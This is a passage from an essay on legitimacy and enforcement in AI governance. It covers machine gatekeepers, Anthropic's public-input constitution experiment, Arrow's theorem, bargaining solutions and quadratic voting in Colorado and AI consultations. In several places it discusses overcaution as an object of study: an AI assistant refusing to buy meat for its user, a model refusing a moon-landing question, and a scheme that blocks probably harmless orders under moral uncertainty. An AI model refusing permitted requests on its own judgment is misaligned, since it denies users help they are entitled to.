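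A gatekeeper weakens this argument because it can hold the controller to any figure, however it was chosen. Contractarians may still welcome a gatekeeper, because it can protect a bargain after the balance of power shifts. If the operators' fallback rose from 0 to 0.3, Binmore would expect them to reopen the agreement and press for Nash's new figure of 0.767. A gatekeeper they could not switch off would hold them to the originally agreed 0.667.

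But someone has to choose to install the gatekeeper, and that choice creates its own compliance problem. David Dalrymple, who directed Safeguarded AI before Ammann, modelled it as a game between two rivals, either companies or states. Each either limits itself to AI with quantitative safety guarantees or builds AI in the mainstream way. The table gives the first rival's expected utility, and the game is the same for the second.

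| | Second rival chooses safe design | Second rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| First rival chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| First rival chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each rival does best by making the choice it expects the other to make, whether that is safe design or the mainstream approach, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Safe design is the better choice only if a rival thinks the other is more than about 57% likely to choose it. Verification could help provide that confidence, and Dalrymple hoped that developers would eventually check one another's certificates of compliance with international norms.

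The model depends on some strong assumptions, including that mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident that destroys all value, compared with 0.6% for safe design. If that 50% fell below about a third and nothing else changed, mainstream AI would be the better choice for each rival, whatever the other did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The rivals might also disagree about the risk, and then each could be playing a different game.

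After a gatekeeper is installed, someone still has to update its model of the grid, repair it and keep paying for it. A developer could also leave by running a different system outside the gatekeeper, perhaps in another country. To prevent this, states would need to monitor developers and impose penalties, so enforcement would again depend on a sovereign like Hobbes's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes postponing AI far more capable than humans, potentially for decades, acknowledges that its plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk".

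Stability is therefore still a reason to bargain with anyone who can block, disable or bypass the gatekeeper, including developers, governments and perhaps the engineers who maintain it. It is probably no longer a reason to bargain with the residents, whose refusal to cooperate used to matter. A bargain made only for stability could now leave them out, so anyone who wants to include them needs another reason, such as fairness.

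Reliable enforcement might also change which terms people would agree to. Binmore argues that bargaining behind a veil of ignorance leads to Harsanyi's utilitarian result when an outside power can hold people to the agreement. In the earlier example of ten people choosing a policy for power cuts, they would pick the cheapest one, and whoever turned out to depend on a ventilator would have to accept a utility of 1. Without enforcement, that person would break the agreement as soon as the veil lifted, so the parties would need terms that share the gains more evenly.

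Under Binmore's alternative, a person with little bargaining power might still get little, because he measures an even share by a society's own view of how much each person deserves, and expects that view to change over time until the result matches Nash's solution. But if he is right about enforcement, a gatekeeper would make it easier to impose terms that sacrifice a few people for a higher total.

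### Compliance without authority

Hobbes's sovereign can punish subjects, but Hobbes thought they were obliged to obey because they had authorized the sovereign to act for them. A machine gatekeeper has no such authority of its own. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that a gunman can force a victim to hand over money without giving the victim an obligation to do so. A gatekeeper doesn't even need a threat, because it blocks the action.

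A duty to obey still matters when a machine enforces the rules, because some people will still be able to disobey. An engineer who knows how to bypass the gatekeeper has to decide whether to do it, and a minister who can order her to do it has to decide whether to give the order. If a power cut is about to kill a patient and the specification forbids the only remedy, the engineer needs to know whether she owes the rule any obedience. If the rule has no authority and is merely enforced by a machine, her only reasons to follow it are whatever good it does and the penalty for getting caught. Authority would give her a further reason, even if she thought the rule slightly wrong.

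Bargaining or democratic decision could supply that missing authority, for the same reasons as before. If the operators really promised to stay at 0.667, they would break their promise by hiring someone to disable the gatekeeper. If Parliament chose the figure, the engineer might have a duty to obey it because she had an equal say in the decision. She would have to weigh that duty against the patient's life, and most defenders of democracy would allow her to break the rule.

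### Laws that nobody can break

Democracies sometimes learn that a law is bad because people refuse to obey it. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920, but many Americans went on drinking, and the ban was lifted in 1933. Similarly, millions of people did not pay Britain's poll tax after it took effect in England and Wales in 1990, and the government replaced it in 1993. Binmore uses Prohibition to explain why harsh penalties often fail when nearly everyone is guilty, because any particular person is too unlikely to be punished. If AI systems had run the breweries, deliveries and payments, and a gatekeeper had made them comply, Prohibition might have lasted longer.

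Non-compliance is a crude and unequal check, though. Rich people can often evade taxes that others have to pay. After the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, officials across the American South resisted for years, and the children they kept out of white schools would have been better off with a rule that nobody could break. Someone who values democracy for giving people an equal say has reason to welcome laws that a powerful minority can't ignore.

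Gatekeepers restrain AI systems directly, so citizens could still march, strike and vote. But citizens might lose the protection they get when officials refuse to carry out an order. Suppose a government tells the grid operator to cut the power to a city during protests. Human engineers might refuse, delay or tell a journalist. An AI controller would cut the power if its specification permitted it, and the proof would show that the action complied with the specification. Ammann raises a related worry about whether institutions can adopt these tools "without losing the channels" through which people now keep those institutions aligned with human interests.

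A legislature could restore part of this check by letting a court suspend a specification or by requiring several officials to approve dangerous commands. It could also make each specification expire unless legislators voted to renew it, but then the side that preferred the rule that applied after expiry would have an advantage in the debate over renewal.

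## Collective Constitutional AI: public votes on principles for a chatbot

Training enforces rules less reliably than a gatekeeper does, but a company that trains a chatbot still has to choose the rules. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tried letting the public choose them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, asked about a thousand Americans to propose principles and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), who ran the project, describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

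The project used Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, with entries such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, an AI system picks which of two answers better fits these principles, and the chatbot learns to give answers like the ones picked. A different list therefore produces a somewhat different chatbot.

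### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which its tools did not cover. Only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family could take part. Huang and colleagues added this filter because pilots without it had attracted spam, but it also excluded people who did not follow AI and would still be affected by it.

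Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. The researchers started the list with 21 examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

During moderation, the researchers cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training could not satisfy, such as having the AI report illegal activity. Removing such requests makes sense if the only question is how to train the model. But the person who asked for this reporting may have wanted Anthropic to build a way of doing it.

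Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement got a score called group-aware consensus, which is the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller group would score 0.70, while one supported by 86% of each group would score about 0.74. The larger group had nearly twice as many members, so the first statement would have more support overall, but the second would rank higher. Huang and colleagues chose this rule to protect minorities from the majority.

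A statement needed far more than a majority to enter the constitution, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of rule by the majority. Each statement's score was the product of the two groups' rates of agreement, and the lowest score that got in was about 0.723, so at least 72% of each group had to agree. This method is closer to Nash's bargaining solution, which multiplies each party's gain from the deal. As in a bargain between two parties, the groups counted equally whatever their size, so one person's vote in the smaller group could move a score nearly twice as much as a vote in the larger one.

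The researchers set the cut-off to match Anthropic's own constitution, not to reflect a view about how much agreement a rule needs. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas as well. This made the two constitutions easier to compare and the training less likely to fail. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, they had 75 principles. They gave each principle the same weight, although voters may have cared much more about not threatening humanity than about getting the most creative response.

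Voters also saw a statement that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither made the list, because the groups disagreed about both. The accepted principles could still conflict, since one calls for the least harmful response and another for the response most likely to go along with the conversation "without filter". Huang and colleagues did not ask participants how to weigh such principles against each other and left the trade-offs to the model.

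### How the trained model behaved

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. To see whether the differences mattered, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer some factual questions. For example, it explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was fake, whereas the other model refused.

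On political survey questions, however, the public model's answers matched those of Americans less well than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. This is not necessarily a failure, because people can want a chatbot to be impartial without being impartial themselves. None of the tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution.

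Participants mostly agreed. On the median statement, the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of common ground that could transcend party divisions. This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone can agree that a chatbot should be respectful and still disagree about how it should respond to a request for a joke about a religion.

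### Public input since 2023

Anthropic took one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, into the constitution for the Claude 3 models it released in March 2024, but it did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which the company describes in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) as a detailed account of its vision for Claude and the reasons behind it. People outside the company and several Claude models contributed, according to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. The essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that the document ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of the businesses and individuals who use Claude.

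Anthropic has kept asking for advice. In May 2026, its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reported talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hoped the talks "might inform" the constitution. One conversation about the role of mentors led its researchers to give Claude a tool that reminds it of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude then misbehaved much less in several internal tests. Greg Cootsona, who took part in such talks, told *Scientific American* that Anthropic's staff had said, "These questions have become too big for us".

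Anthropic has also consulted far more people than it did in 2023. *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes AI-run interviews with Claude users in 159 countries. Participants discussed their hopes and fears but did not vote on any rules.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge particular responses instead of general principles. Each person ranked four responses to each of at least five prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for its models, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so concrete cases revealed some conflicts that general principles can hide.

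OpenAI's researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and acknowledged that such an automated process might not provide enough legitimacy. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), as of March 2026 any employee could propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group from across the company approved the final version. Public feedback was one source of ideas for changes, but neither company has given the public a binding vote.

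### Equal votes as a source of authority

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron bases the case for voting on what he calls the "circumstances of politics", in which people need a common decision but disagree in good faith about what it should be. A majority vote lets them act together without pretending to agree. Waldron argues that it also respects each person, because it gives each person's view the most weight it can have if all views are to count equally. A losing voter can therefore think that the majority is wrong about justice and still have reason to accept its law.

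Thomas Christiano adds, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), that people must be able to see that society treats them as equals. Everyone's judgment is fallible and tends to favour their own interests. A wise ruler who weighed all interests equally could not show this to people who disagree about what their interests are, but they can all see that they have an equal vote. Christiano thinks this gives democratic laws authority, because someone who disobeys them puts their own judgment above everyone else's. A majority loses that authority if it takes away basic liberties or leaves a minority permanently without influence.

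Niko Kolodny's main concern is subordination. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a claim not to be placed below others in a social hierarchy, even if those above them govern well. If everyone has an equal opportunity to influence political decisions, nobody has to regard another person as their superior in this sense. A fair lottery between proposals might also meet this requirement, but a benevolent company that decides for everyone would not.

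The 2023 project met some of these conditions. Huang and colleagues published their data and code, so outsiders can check how votes became principles, which partly provides the visibility that Christiano wants. A sample of 1,002 people can also be democratic. Ancient Athens filled most public offices by lot, and a fair lottery gives every citizen the same chance of being chosen.

But an equal chance of taking part requires a lottery open to everyone the rule will affect, and people outside the United States or without an interest in AI had no chance. More importantly, the votes did not settle which rules Claude would follow. On Waldron's account, an equal vote must have as much weight as equality allows, but in a consultation the company decides how much weight the votes have and can give them none. In Kolodny's terms, the participants were equal to one another but all subordinate to Anthropic.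 The same is true of OpenAI's participants, whose rankings were only advice.

Anthropic could answer part of this objection by promising in advance to adopt whatever the public chose. Participants would then have a claim against the company if it broke the promise, but the promise alone would not give the chosen rules authority over someone in Kenya who had no vote.

### Whether a democratic process can justify coercion

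Steingrüber and Baum (2025) doubt that authority is the main problem. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, they give the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat but doesn't command its user to become a vegetarian. They argue that the more pressing question is whether the people who chose the assistant's rules are coercing the user, and whether a democratic process would make that permissible. This is usually called a question of legitimacy.

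A defender of democratic alignment would first have to show that the assistant coerces anyone. It probably doesn't if users can easily switch to another assistant or walk to a butcher, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers, but it may well coerce users if every shop accepts orders only through that assistant.

The defender must also show that such coercion would be unjustified without a vote. The usual argument is that reasonable people disagree about eating meat and nobody can prove who is right. Steingrüber and Baum ask how the defender can be sure that coercion needs a justification if moral questions are that uncertain. It is also possible to choose under moral uncertainty without a vote, for example by scoring each option under every moral theory and weighting the scores by how likely each theory is to be right. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that buying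 meat is fine, in which case blocking it loses 10 points, and a 40% chance that it is seriously wrong, in which case allowing it loses 20. Blocking then loses 6 points on average and allowing loses 8, so the expert would block the order despite thinking it is probably harmless, which might reasonably annoy a user who gives the theories different weights.

Even if coercion needs a justification, a democratic process may not supply one. Its rules, such as one person, one vote, rest on disputable moral assumptions, and a vote on those rules would need rules as well. The process may also produce only what nearly everyone already accepts, which is too little to regulate an AI system. The 2023 constitution, for example, includes instructions to choose the response that is "most acceptable" and the one with "the most good qualities", but leaves out the dispute between liberty and the common good.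 Someone has to fill such gaps before the model can act in a contested case, and that person's values then govern the user without voters' approval.

Finally, the defender has to show that rules written by experts could not avoid the coercion. Steingrüber and Baum reply that such rules could avoid it too, if users always had several assistants with different values to choose from. They conclude that experts and votes may each be insufficient alone, and suggest combining them and preventing any company from gaining a monopoly.

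Letting people choose between assistants is a good answer for the meat-eater. It also weakens Waldron's argument in that case, because people who can each pick an assistant do not need a common decision. Choice helps much less when the rule protects other people. If one assistant refuses to help design a weapon and another agrees, the potential victims gain nothing from the competition. A country has only one electricity grid, so nobody can switch to a supplier with a stricter blackout cap. In such cases, people still need a common rule and a way to choose it.

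### A voting cycle over refuse, warn and comply

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to fast for ten days. It could refuse, answer with a warning, or simply comply. Three groups of 100 voters rank the options as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Refuse | Warn | Comply | Long fasts are dangerous |
| Informative | Warn | Comply | Refuse | People should get the facts, including the risks |
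| Blunt | Comply | Refuse | Warn | A chatbot should answer plainly or stay out of it |

"Refuse" beats "warn" by 200 votes to 100, because the cautious and blunt groups prefer it. "Warn" beats "comply" by the same margin, and "comply" beats "refuse". The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever option wins, two thirds of the voters prefer one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

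If the voters choose in two rounds, whoever sets the order can make any of the three options win without changing anyone's mind. When the first vote is between refuse and warn, refuse wins and then loses to comply. Starting with warn and comply makes refuse the final winner, and starting with comply and refuse makes warn the final winner.

Huang and colleagues' rule would avoid the cycle. Suppose the software identifies these three groups and each voter agrees with their first two choices. Each option then has the support of 200 of the 300 voters, but nobody in the third group agrees with it. All three options score zero, so none enters the constitution, and the model has to answer the question about fasting without guidance from the voters.

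Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority rule. His theorem covers every method that can turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a single collective ranking. It imposes two further conditions:

- Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

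With a finite number of voters, the only methods that satisfy both conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Majority voting on each pair of options satisfies both and has no dictator, but in the fasting example it fails to produce a ranking. A method that gives two points for a first choice and one for a second always produces a ranking, but voters can reverse the order of two options just by changing where they put the third. Arrow's independence condition differs from Nash's axiom of the same name, which is about what happens when options disappear.

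In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker concluded from these results that there is no popular will for an election to discover. Different fair methods can select different winners from the same preferences, and a politician can exploit a cycle unnoticed because outsiders see only the votes, not the full rankings. In his view, voting can only let people remove officials they dislike. If he is right, Huang and colleagues could not have found the public's will about chatbots, however large their sample, because another reasonable scoring rule could have produced a different constitution.

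### Mackie, and Coleman and Ferejohn, on Riker

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical examples, including Riker's claim that majority preferences were cyclical in the American presidential election of 1860. He argued that nearly all of the examples were mistaken and that harmful cycles are very rare. If voters in a large electorate ranked three options at random, the chance of a cycle would be only about 9%, and real voters do not rank options at random.

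People often agree at least that refuse, warn and comply run from most to least cautious, and most who favour one end will prefer the middle to the other end. The economist Duncan Black showed that no cycle can arise if everyone's preferences fit this pattern. In the example, only the blunt group breaks it, by ranking warn last. If 51 of its 100 members switched to comply first, warn second and refuse third, warn would beat refuse by 151 votes to 149. Warn already beats comply, so there would no longer be a cycle.

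Mackie's reply is less convincing when people are dividing money. Suppose three regions vote on how to share £90 million saved by an AI grid controller. The first two can form a majority for a split of 45, 45 and 0. The third can then offer the first 60, 0 and 30, which both prefer. The second can counter with 0, 40 and 50, which it and the third prefer, but the first two prefer the original split to that one. If each region cares only about its own share, any split can lose to another. Voters who also care about fairness might settle on 30 each, but that depends on their good will.

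In *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986), Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied to Riker that voting can have a purpose other than detecting a popular will. A procedure might be worth following because it is fair, or because it is good at finding correct answers, as Condorcet's jury theorem suggests. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 52% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Coleman and Ferejohn also argued that Riker's argument undermines his own view, because if election results are as arbitrary as he claims, voters cannot rely on them to remove the officials who deserve to go.

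The jury theorem depends on favourable assumptions. If each person has only a 48% chance of being right, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum add that people influence one another's judgments, that the same theorem could be applied to a panel of experts, and that it assumes a correct answer exists. This last assumption is awkward for anyone who favours a vote on the grounds that moral questions have no provable answer.

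Waldron's, Christiano's and Kolodny's arguments do not depend on a popular will either, because they concern how people treat one another when they decide. The cycle still causes some difficulty for these arguments, because if the order of votes determines the winner, people need an equal say over the agenda as well as equal votes. In the 2023 project, the researchers decided which statements to remove and where to put the cut-off.

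### Whether bargaining escapes the problem

Bargaining formulas work well for dividing the £90 million. If the regions get nothing without an agreement and value money in the same way, Nash's solution gives each of them £30 million, and no coalition can reopen the deal by itself. Arrow's theorem does not apply because the formula uses more information than rankings contain, but someone has to supply that information.

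The formula's result depends on what happens if the talks fail. As in the grid example, a group that already has its favourite outcome will not accept a change unless the others offer it something in return. So if the chatbot refuses to discuss fasting until the three groups agree, it will keep refusing, and the same is true if it warns or complies. The starting point therefore determines the outcome, much as the order of the votes did.

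A neutral starting point might be that nobody gets a chatbot. Suppose each group finds that exactly as bad as its last choice, and assign both a utility of 0 and its first choice a utility of 1. The formula also needs a utility for the second choice, which the rankings don't provide. If every group puts it at 0.5, Nash's solution is a chatbot that picks one of the three responses at random with equal chances. If the cautious group puts it at 0.9, the informative group at 0.5 and the blunt group at 0.1, the chatbot should warn 58% of the time, comply 42% of the time and never refuse, even though no group's ranking has changed. With thousands of questions and millions of users, a developer would have to estimate these utilities from surveys or behaviour.

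The answer also depends on which bargaining solution is used. With the second set of utilities, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would have the chatbot refuse about 26% of the time. Riker's complaint therefore applies to bargaining as well. If the existence of several reasonable voting methods shows that there is no popular will to discover, then by the same reasoning there is no single fair bargain, since several bargaining formulas are also reasonable.

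### Testing AI systems against voting axioms

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) use the axioms for a more modest purpose. They treat an AI system as a voting method that receives a user's prompt and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the answer, then selects one output. For example, a chatbot that advises school leavers on degrees might take instructions from education authorities, parents' associations and universities.

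One axiom, participation, requires that people never end up worse off for having stated their preferences. A tester could run the chatbot on the same prompt with and without one university's instructions, record which answer suits that university better, and repeat this over thousands of prompts. The result is a percentage, which is more useful than a proof for systems that behave unpredictably. Another test compares the chatbot's answer with the one it gives without using anyone's preferences. If everyone prefers the second answer, the consultation has made things worse.

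Bachmann and colleagues also want public input at more stages than Anthropic's experiment allowed. People could decide whether to permit a use of AI, which data to train on, and what standard a system must meet before release. For numerical thresholds, they suggest taking the median proposal. If five people propose limiting serious blackouts to one every 5, 10, 23, 50 and 100 years, the median is one every 23 years. The person who wants one every 100 years gains nothing by demanding one every 1,000, because the median would stay the same. Under Nash's formula, the residents in the earlier grid example did gain by hiding how much they feared risk.

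Bachmann and colleagues propose a framework but have not tried it on a real system. They exclude the developer from the people whose preferences the system combines, because the developer ultimately decides what the system looks like. A company could therefore pass the participation test on every prompt and still stop accepting anyone's preferences in its next release.

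## Quadratic voting in Colorado and in AI consultations

When everyone has one vote, a person who barely cares about a rule counts as much as someone whose life it would change. Suppose a rule for an AI system would benefit 60 people by 1 point each and harm 40 others by 3 points each. It passes 60 to 40, although the losers lose 120 points in total and the winners gain only 60. Political scientists call this the intensity problem. Robert Dahl asked in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) whether majority rule still makes sense when the minority cares far more than the majority.

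Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, imagine two couples deciding after dinner whether to play bridge, go to the cinema, listen to music or chat. Three of them don't much mind, but Mr. Smith is tired and can't face bridge. His friends would probably let him have his way, but strangers voting on a law can't see how strongly the others feel, and if claiming to feel strongly were enough to win, everybody would claim it.

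A common remedy is to require a larger majority. A two-thirds threshold would block the rule above, but also a rule that gave 60 people 3 points each and took only 1 point each from the other 40. Posner and Weyl's *Voting Squared* (2015) examines the appeal of such thresholds and argues for quadratic voting instead.

### Buying votes at a rising price

In quadratic voting, people buy votes with credits, and n votes on an issue cost n² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so the second vote adds 3 credits and the third adds 5.

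Suppose each person who gains from the AI rule would pay up to 2 credits for one more vote. Those who lose have three times as much at stake, so they would pay up to 6. The first group buys one vote each, because a second would cost 3 more credits. The second group buys three each, because a fourth would cost 7 more. The rule now fails by 120 votes to 60, the same ratio as total losses to total gains.

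Only a quadratic price makes each extra vote cost a fixed amount more than the last, so someone who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes. If n votes cost n³ credits instead, a second vote would cost 7 more credits, so everybody would stop at one and the rule would pass. At a flat price of 3 credits a vote, those who gain from the rule would buy none, while those who lose would keep buying until they ran out of credits.

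Quadratic voting works only if people have something else to spend their credits on. If everyone gets 100 free credits for a single yes-or-no question, they may as well spend them all. Each person then casts 10 votes, so a rule that 60 people support and 40 oppose passes by 600 to 400, the same outcome as under majority rule.

Votes reveal how strongly people feel only when people have to divide their credits between issues. Suppose the same 60 people also gain 3 points each from a second rule, which the same 40 people oppose. If a vote is equally likely to change the outcome on either rule, it makes sense for each person to buy votes on each rule in proportion to the points they have at stake.

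| What the 40 lose on each rule | First rule, for and against | Second rule, for and against |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on the first, 1 on the second | 190 to 379, fails | 569 to 126, passes |
| 3 on the first, 9 on the second | 190 to 126, passes | 569 to 379, passes |

In the top row, the minority blocks the rule it cares about most and gives way on the other. In the bottom row, it has three times as much at stake as the majority on both rules, and it loses both. Equal credits can show which issues matter most to a person, but not whether they matter more to her than to someone else. The first rule also fails in the top row and passes in the bottom row, although nobody's stake in it changed, because the second rule became more threatening to the minority. Whoever chooses which issues go on the same ballot therefore has some control over the results.

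### Lalley and Weyl's theorem

The main mathematical result avoids this problem by having voters pay in money, which they could have spent on anything. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) consider a choice between two options. Voters act strategically, and each knows how much the choice is worth to her but not to the others, whose values are drawn independently from a range that everybody knows. Lalley and Weyl proved that, as the number of voters grows, the expected loss compared with always picking the option with the greater total value shrinks to zero.

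The simple argument for this assumes that every voter has the same chance of tipping the result, which Lalley and Weyl show isn't quite true. When most of the value lies on one side, the total number of votes settles near a fixed figure, and someone with an extreme opposing view might find it worth buying enough votes to overturn the result alone. But the chance that the electorate contains such a person is roughly inversely proportional to its size, so the theorem still holds.

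Value here means willingness to pay. Suppose 60 poor people would each gain 3 points from a rule and 40 rich people would each lose 1, but a rich person will pay £10 to avoid losing a point and a poor person can pay only £1 to gain one. Each poor person then buys votes in proportion to £3 and each rich person in proportion to £10, so the rule fails by 400 to 180, although it would do far more good than harm. It would pass under majority rule. Giving everyone equal credits removes the advantage of wealth, but the theorem then no longer applies.

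The theorem also assumes that voters carefully calculate how many votes to buy. In a large electorate, one vote is so unlikely to change the outcome that a rational voter would usually buy only a tiny fraction of a vote. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) think real voters would mostly respond to social and psychological forces instead, as they do in ordinary elections. If so, the result would depend on how much people enjoy expressing their views as well as on how much they have at stake.

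### Budget votes in the Colorado legislature

Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives tried quadratic voting with free credits in 2019. The Colorado Sun reported that more than 100 bills costing over $120 million were competing for $40 million. The year before, each member had voted for 15 bills, which left a "big blob" of bills with similar support, according to Chris Hansen, who chaired the appropriations committee.

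This time each member got 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills. Nine votes for one bill used 81 tokens and left enough for four votes on another. Members voted anonymously by computer. A bill on the pay gap between men and women came first with 60 votes. Hansen said the poll showed much more clearly what his colleagues cared about.

Party leaders treated the ranking as advice. They combined it with a list from the Senate, funded some low-ranked bills they thought too important to drop, and trimmed the cost of others, so that more than 40 bills got money. Two of the session's most significant proposals, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, had received few votes. Hansen thought members had saved their tokens because they expected those bills to go ahead anyway. That was sensible, but it means the vote totals partly reflect members' guesses about what the leaders would do.

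It is unclear whether the method changed anything. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills, and Senator Rachel Zenzinger, who ran that process, thought it reached a similar outcome more simply. Hansen himself said many of the bills would have received money under any procedure.

Colorado officials went on using the method. *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, by the RadicalxChange foundation, describes a task force of ten public and private agencies that used it to vote on 19 proposals for behavioural health. The foundation promotes quadratic voting and supplied the software. The task force strongly favoured creating a new state agency, and the governor agreed. In other cases the governor's office did not adopt the results, which disappointed some participants. Both Democratic caucuses in the legislature held quadratic polls from 2021 to 2023, and Senate Republicans held one in 2022.

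By then some legislators had begun to object. KUNC's *A secret ballot system at Colorado’s statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022) reported on a bill by Senator Kerry Donovan to spend $3 million a year on investigating wildfires. The Senate passed it unanimously, but it never got another hearing in the House. Donovan blamed its low rank in the poll and said that lobbyists knew when the poll would take place and emailed members beforehand. Hansen replied that it was a preference poll, not a vote, and that anonymity protected members from pressure by their peers. He and other leaders refused to release the results.

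In January 2024 a Denver judge ruled that the secret polls broke the state's open meetings law (The Colorado Sun, 2024). The Democrats had argued that the polls were not official action because every spending bill still needed public hearings and votes. But a bill that ranked low might never reach a public vote, so the advisory poll could be the final decision on it. The judge said the caucuses could continue if they published how each member voted. They switched to another process that spring, according to Goodland's *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*.

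The ruling shows a problem with quadratic voting among representatives. Voters can't hold legislators to account for choices they never see. But if the choices are public, a lobbyist or party leader can check that a member spent her tokens as promised, which makes the tokens easier to buy or trade. A secret ballot makes more sense for ordinary citizens, who don't have to account for their votes.

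### The Inclusive.AI experiments

The computer scientist Tanusree Sharma and colleagues used a grant from OpenAI to test quadratic voting on a question about AI. Their platform, Inclusive.AI, borrows from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online groups that record their votes on a blockchain. DAOs usually give members votes in proportion to the tokens they own, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), so wealthy members can dominate.

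*Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports on 177 participants, of whom 102 came from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan and 75 were blind people in the United States. Participants saw images that OpenAI's DALL·E had made for the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", and discussed gender stereotypes first with a chatbot and then with one another. They then divided tokens among four options: keep the model as it was, use more information about the user, track and apply users' preferences, or add specific flags to requests.

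About half of the participants voted quadratically. For the rest, votes rose in direct proportion to tokens. In each group, the researchers either gave everyone the same number of tokens or gave 80% of the tokens to a fifth of its members.

The voting method had only a modest effect on people's choices. In the first group, tracking preferences received the largest average share of tokens under all four set-ups. Among the blind participants, flags received the largest share under three of the four. The method made a statistically significant difference to how the first group divided its tokens, but not to how the blind participants divided theirs. Even in the first group, the difference was no longer significant once the analysis allowed the method and the distribution of tokens to interact. *Inclusive.AI*, an earlier report on the project by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, had suggested a stronger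 effect by stressing that different set-ups led to different winners.

Participants' opinions of the process were also mixed. Those who voted quadratically thought it fairer, but rated it lower for participation and civil liberties. Quadratic voting with equal tokens scored highest for giving people a meaningful voice. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* says the project found that people see a method as fairer and more democratic when it registers how strongly they feel and gives everyone an equal say, but it omits the lower ratings. With so many measures and fewer than 60 people in each set-up, a few of the differences in either direction could be due to chance.

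In a second experiment, reported in *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), Sharma, Potter and colleagues asked 114 Americans how a model should describe a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. The option "Provide more specific facts" received the largest average share of tokens under every set-up. Some participants doubted that developers would act on the vote. In the other study, a blind participant worried that developers would think it "too much work" to meet disabled people's needs.

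Neither experiment tested much of what quadratic voting is designed to do, because each asked about only one proposal with four options. People could show how much they preferred one option to another, but not how much the whole subject mattered to them. For example, someone who didn't care about stereotypes in images couldn't save her tokens for a question about privacy. A better test would put ten or twenty disputed questions about a chatbot on one ballot. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, nobody had put community governance of AI alignment into practice as of June 2026.

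### Vote trading, bargaining and outside options

Legislators have always been able to show informally how strongly they feel about a proposal, by trading votes. Suppose three districts have one vote each. A new battery store in the first district would be worth 5 points to that district and cost each of the others 1 point in taxes. A store in the second district would do the same for that district. Each proposal would lose two to one on its own, but both pass if the first two districts support each other's stores. Those districts gain 4 points each and the third loses 2, for a total gain of 6.

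If each store were worth only 1.5 points to its own district, the first two districts would still trade votes because each would gain half a point, but the third would lose 2, for a total loss of 1. In vote trading, only the traders' strength of feeling affects the outcome.

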